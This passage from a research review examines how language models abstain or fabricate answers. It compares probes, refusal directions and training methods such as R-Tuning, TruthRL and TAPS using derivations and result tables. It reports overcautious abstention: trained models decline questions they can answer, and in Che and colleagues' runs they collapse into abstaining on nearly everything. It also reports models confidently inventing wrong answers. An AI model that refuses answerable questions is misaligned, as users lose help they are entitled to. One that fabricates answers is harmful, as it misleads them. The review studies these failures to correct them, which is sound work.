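Two other studies found a shared component. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, report that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a dominant direction and that features specific to each appear sharply only in the final layers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differed as little as possible, such as "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, steering in the middle layers with the direction from any one type of pair also changed how often the model abstained on the others.

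Itai and colleagues sampled three replies to every query, which could have shown how often the same query produced both an answer and an abstention. But they report only the average abstention rate and its variation between runs. These figures can hide changes on individual queries, as in the earlier temperature sweep.

### Is fabrication a failure of control?

Nguyen and colleagues base their claim on the margin separating answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance. This shows that the network has some information about answerability across the whole set, but not that it had this information on the particular questions the models wrongly answered. With an AUROC of 0.811, many of the errors could be cases in which the network internally represented an unanswerable question as answerable.

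The trained policy offers a partial test. If a model answers despite a clear internal sign that it shouldn't, a policy that uses the model's components well should catch the error. The policy caught most of the errors on KUQ, which supports the control explanation. On SQuAD 2.0 it let through almost as many unsupported answers as the margin did, so either the sign was missing or the policy didn't detect it.

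Even the KUQ result may partly reflect the wording of the questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models on SelfAware, a dataset whose unanswerable questions, like KUQ's, lack a definite answer. Probes separated the answerable from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, the word-based classifier fell to 0.59. Methods that used the models' internal states fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, so the models still had some information beyond the wording.

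When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one but also to 57% of the sound ones. Giving the instruction only when a probe of the model's hidden states flagged the question lowered those figures to 42% and 14%, so the objections were better targeted. The model therefore made poor use of the information in its hidden states on its own, as the control explanation predicts.

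Half-remembered facts pose a different problem, because a question about a minor politician's birthplace, for example, has a definite answer and contains no sign that it can't be answered. Nguyen and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the fabrications in the earlier experiments on birthdays, trivia and SimpleQA.

Wagner sorted questions into three groups: those a model answered correctly, those it could in principle have answered but got wrong, and those with no answer. A probe for answerability gave Gemma 2 2B average scores of 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the three groups, so questions the model got wrong scored almost the same as those it got right. The training labels don't fully explain this result, because the wrongly answered questions still scored much closer to the correct group than to the group with no answer when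 the probe was trained without any of them.

So when a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question, its hidden state may contain no sign of unanswerability for a later layer to act on, though it can still contain other signs of a likely error. In the same study, separate probes for correctness had an AUROC of about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger ones. The probes on repeated errors, described earlier, also did better than chance.

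Those signs are more useful for some kinds of error than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that the model strongly associates with the subject from answers that have little connection to it. According to the paper, hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For the strongly associated errors, detection in Llama fell to an AUROC of roughly 0.48 to 0.69. Better control would do little for these errors, because their internal signals are much like those of a correctly recalled fact.

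A large gap between a probe's score and a model's replies can also exaggerate how much of its knowledge the model fails to use. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But an AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on a threshold, so the difference between them doesn't measure lost knowledge. Some of the gap could come from where the threshold is set, as with the model that always answered YES.

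*Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which provides the closest evidence on half-remembered facts, tested six models on recalling names. Signals computed from the models, including a probe and the spread of sampled answers, separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.84, but the models' own descriptions of their uncertainty did not. How often the other five models failed on a name predicted a model's failure better than any probe did. The probes may therefore have been detecting that a name was hard in general, rather than that this particular model was failing to recall it.

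## Training models to say "I don't know"

Researchers can switch abstention on and off by altering a network's hidden states, but developers normally use training to change when a model abstains. The early methods train a model on examples of when to abstain. Someone first has to find out which questions the model can't answer, and these differ from model to model.

### Testing a model on its own training questions

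In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They then trained the model to give the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model answers a new question and then says whether it is sure, and a reply of "unsure" can count as an abstention.

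A second version sorts the questions without using the reference answers. It draws ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7, computes their entropy and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. This version usually did better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Because the cut-off is always half, a question's label also depends on which other questions are in the set.

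In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also drew ten answers per question, but counted a question as known only if all ten were right. They trained the model to respond to each of the remaining questions by saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. They call this Idk-SFT. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example replies.

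By this standard, Llama 2 7B Chat knew 45% of the trivia questions in the test set. After training, it answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly under greedy decoding. It abstained on the other 65.4%, including 19.2% that counted as known, which is more than two fifths of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Further training on preferences between replies raised correct answers to 39.3%, but abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6% of the test set.

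Labels made for one model work less well for training another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made for a Mistral model, the combined share of correct answers and appropriate abstentions fell from 74.8% to 69.0%, and with labels made for a Baichuan model it fell to 61.9%. This suggests that the labels partly reflect what a particular model knows, but the Mistral and Baichuan sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which alone would make Llama abstain more.

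### How a cut-off turns a success rate into a label

A model's success rate on a question can be anything from 0 to 1, but the label has only two values. If 93% of the model's sampled answers are right, it gets ten right in a row 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). Labelling that question twice would give different labels about half the time.

For comparison, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of R-Tuning with the cut-off at the other extreme. This version draws 256 answers per question and labels the question "I don't know" only if none is right. The table gives the calculated chance of an "I don't know" label under each rule. The first column applies to R-Tuning's single attempt if that attempt is a random draw.

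| True success rate | One draw must be right | All ten must be right | One of 256 must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| 0.003 | 99.7% | 100% | 46% |

If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the ten-draw rule will almost certainly label it unknown and the 256-draw rule will almost certainly label it known. Labels based on repeated draws are stable when the model's accuracy on a question is far from the cut-off, and close to random when it is near the cut-off.

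Unstable labels can teach a model to be inconsistent. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a large group, all with a success rate of 0.93, and about half of them are labelled with an abstention and half with an answer. As in Kalai and colleagues' idealised setting, the model imitates these examples best by abstaining about half the time, so repeated samples on a new question like these would include both abstentions and answers. None of these studies measured this effect.

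### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning needs no labels prepared in advance. The model generates several replies to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training uses a method called GRPO, which takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average for a group of replies to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one abstention and one fabrication, the rewards of 0 and −1 become +1 and −1, so training favours the abstention. Under a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer, both replies score the same, so training favours neither. If a group contains an abstention and a right answer, both rewards favour the right answer.

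Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it with retrieved documents in the prompt. The abstention column shows the responses left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
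| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the earlier argument about grading incentives. TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and still raised accuracy. It also carried over better to other subjects. On school mathematics, TruthRL abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, while R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%, even though the untrained model solved most of them.

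### Why the reward favours all or nothing

Let *a* be the probability that the model abstains on a question, and *p* the probability that it is right when it answers. Its expected reward is

a × 0 + (1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)] = (1 − a)(2p − 1)

If p is above one half, answering earns a positive reward on average, so the best policy is never to abstain; if p is below one half, the best policy is always to abstain. A mixture does as well only when p is exactly one half. With p = 0.4, for example, abstaining on 30% of draws earns −0.14 on average, while abstaining every time earns 0. The reward therefore discourages a model from abstaining on some draws and answering on others.

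Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength written β. Suppose that the mix of answers stays fixed, so that only the abstention probability can change from its starting value a₀. The quantity to maximise is then

(1 − a)(2p − 1) − β [a ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − a₀))]

Setting its slope to zero gives

a/(1 − a) = a₀/(1 − a₀) × exp(−(2p − 1)/β)

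Training multiplies the starting odds of abstaining by a factor that depends on p and β. For any positive β, the trained model sometimes abstains and sometimes answers. With a₀ = 0.30, p = 0.4 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds of 0.43 by e², or 7.39. The new odds are 3.17, an abstention probability of about 76%. The table applies the formula to other values, keeping a₀ at 0.30.

| Success rate when answering | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
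|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 76% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.49 | 34% | 39% | 76% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same balance for a model with a separate abstention setting for each question, and gives typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05. At the low end of that range, the penalty would leave a noticeable mixture only where p is almost exactly one half. If trained models still mix answers and abstentions, the penalty is probably not the main reason. Training may have stopped early, or the model may be unable to estimate p for questions it hasn't practised on.

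The assumption of a fixed mix of answers also matters. If training could freely change the probability of every reply, the best policy at β = 0.1 and p = 0.4 would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. A model can get close to that on training questions by learning their answers, but on a new question it would need information about which of its candidate answers is right.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

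A model can make fewer errors by abstaining more, even if it picks which questions to skip at random. A fair comparison therefore needs both *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and *risk*, the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy has a lower risk than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

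In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained abstention with an external threshold, which withholds an answer when a separate confidence score is too low. They set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions. They tested all nine combinations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

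At a fixed coverage c, they split risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G(answering) − ((1 − c)/c) × G(distinguishing)

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate with no abstention. G(answering) is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G(distinguishing) is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the starting model got wrong. In a made-up example, a model starts with 50 errors on 100 questions. Training corrects a net 3 of them, and the model then abstains on 40 questions, 32 of which it originally got wrong. That leaves 15 errors among 60 answers, a risk of 25%.

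TruthRL was no better than a threshold on semantic entropy at picking out wrong answers. On average, 84.29% of its abstentions fell on questions that the starting model got wrong, compared with 84.64% for the semantic entropy threshold and 59.47% for a threshold on the answer's average token probability. TruthRL's lower risk came from better answers, with an answering gain of 5.07 percentage points.

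Semantic entropy needs ten extra samples per question to match what TruthRL does in one reply, so training still saves compute. The measure may also slightly overstate TruthRL's performance, because it counts an abstention as correct if the starting model was wrong, even if the trained model would have answered correctly.

If the advantage lies in better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone, then have the model abstain whenever a confidence score falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They take the score from semantic entropy or from a probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer. The table gives average risk over the nine combinations, with each row at the coverage that the trained method reached. UCPO is a newer reinforcement learning method.

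| Trained method | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, no training | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL is narrow. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built for reasoning, where TAPS was about 5 points better. On the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points better. Overall, TAPS seems to match TruthRL while letting the user choose the coverage.

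Accuracy training often weakens the model's own confidence signals, which fits the earlier evidence of more confident errors after tuning. The effect is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia questions, at R-Tuning's coverage, its risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.14% before accuracy training to 9.66% afterwards, even though the model became more accurate. With a probe refitted to the trained model, risk fell from 8.15% to 5.95%. Training seems to have made the spread of sampled answers less informative without removing the corresponding information from the hidden states.

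### Models that settle at one answer rate

In principle, a developer could choose a model's coverage by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's success rate p is above (1 + r)/2. For rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the threshold is therefore 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues found that these changes made little difference. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 51.7%, 50.6% and 47.0% under the three rewards, and coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. In a wider sweep, the model answered nearly everything when abstaining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases changed it little.

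Wei and colleagues had found a wider range of abstention rates with the same three rewards. Their Llama model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions, so a narrow range isn't inevitable. They used retrieved documents, which may have produced more questions of moderate difficulty.

GRPO itself is another possible explanation. Suppose a group has five replies, of which one gives an answer and four abstain. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer scores +2 if right and −2 if wrong, regardless of the abstention reward. Che and colleagues show that this moves the effective threshold back to one half whenever answers are rare.

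They also describe a more severe collapse, in which a model stops answering altogether. This can happen when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points. Because all questions share the network's weights, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once the model nearly always abstains, training can do little to reverse this, because the push from the reward and the pull towards the starting model are both proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of abstaining. This factor is 0.21 when a is 0.30 and about 0.001 when a is 0.999.

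Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, restricting the first token to an answering or abstaining option. On 500 questions the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this drop in all three runs.

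In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again. The researchers deliberately made the training mix hard enough that answering everything would lose points, so the result shows that a collapse is possible but not how common it is. Their proposed remedy resembles TAPS, since the model always answers during training, learns to report its confidence, and abstains only when that confidence falls below a threshold applied after training.

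### Larger penalties for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) vary the penalty for a wrong answer instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule described earlier, with λ = t/(1 − t), so the threshold t for answering is 0.50 at λ = 1 and about 0.91 at λ = 10.

Separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B were trained on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The copy trained with no penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With the penalty λ set between 1 and 5, the copies abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

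An apparent collapse can be temporary. In the λ = 10 run, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%.

On competition mathematics, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to 34%. The penalty therefore controlled coverage, unlike the abstention reward in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. It worked much less well when a single model was trained with varying penalties stated in the prompt, as that model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the same range.

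### Training for reasoning

Many developers train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems with a checkable solution. An abstention then receives no more reward than a wrong guess. *AbstentionBench* found that, on questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable problems but generally made models worse at abstaining. Making models larger had almost no effect on abstention.

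Comparing the saved copies of Tülu 3 shows that the training stage that rewards checkable answers reduced abstention. However, the benchmark uses questions that nobody could answer as posed, such as a mathematics problem with its key facts removed. A model may spot missing information less often without becoming more likely to make up an answer when it has forgotten a fact.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that models were similarly unlikely to abstain on answerable questions. They told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time. But gpt-5-thinking-mini and ChatGPT Astra abstained on more than half of the answerable questions in the tests covered earlier, so training for reasoning doesn't necessarily eliminate abstention.

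### Asking a trained model again

Most of these studies provide little evidence on whether training makes a model abstain consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues judged one greedy reply per question in their main tests, so those tests don't show how often sampled replies would differ.

Wei and colleagues found that before training, when they took the most common of several replies from Llama 3.1 8B, abstentions became more frequent as they drew more replies. The same would happen in the invented case, because its wrong answers differ and split the vote, while its abstentions all count as the same answer. Training for accuracy alone made the model more consistent by removing nearly all its abstentions, however many replies they drew.

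Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to testing consistency in an ordinary trained model. When the λ = 1 model abstained on a logic puzzle, they asked again until it answered or they reached a limit on the number of draws. Abstention fell from 19.5% with one draw to 0.5% with up to 64, while accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. If the remaining replies were all wrong answers, errors rose from 3% to 7%.

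So the model later answered nearly all the puzzles on which it had first abstained. But 64 draws is a lenient test of inconsistency. If the model abstained on each of those puzzles with probability 0.94, it would still answer about the same share of them within 64 draws. The result shows that the abstention probability was usually below 1, but it could still have been high.

The mathematics results suggest the same thing. With λ = 1 and up to 16 draws, the model needed an average of 1.43 draws per problem. About 6% of problems had no answer on the first draw, and these needed roughly seven more draws each, out of a possible 15. That figure could arise if the model abstained with a probability of about 0.88 on each draw for every such problem, or if it always abstained on some of them and soon answered the others.

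On the logic puzzles, when the model abstained and was asked again, about 79% of the answers it then gave were right, well above the 50% needed for answering to be worthwhile. The first abstentions and the later answers could still both be sensible, because the model reasons in writing before it decides and may have failed to solve a puzzle on one draw and solved it on another. That explanation wouldn't apply to a short reply about a birthday, which involves no such reasoning.

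Che and colleagues measured the probability directly from the first token's scores, though only in their restricted set-up. When it had the option to abstain, the 7-billion-parameter model initially answered about half of the questions it could answer. Within ten steps of training on the full mix, it had almost stopped answering them. In the comparison run, which removed the hard questions' reward signal, the probability of answering rose to 0.93 over the same ten steps. Training can therefore make abstention much more consistent, but the other questions a model trains on can determine whether it consistently answers or abstains on questions it knows.
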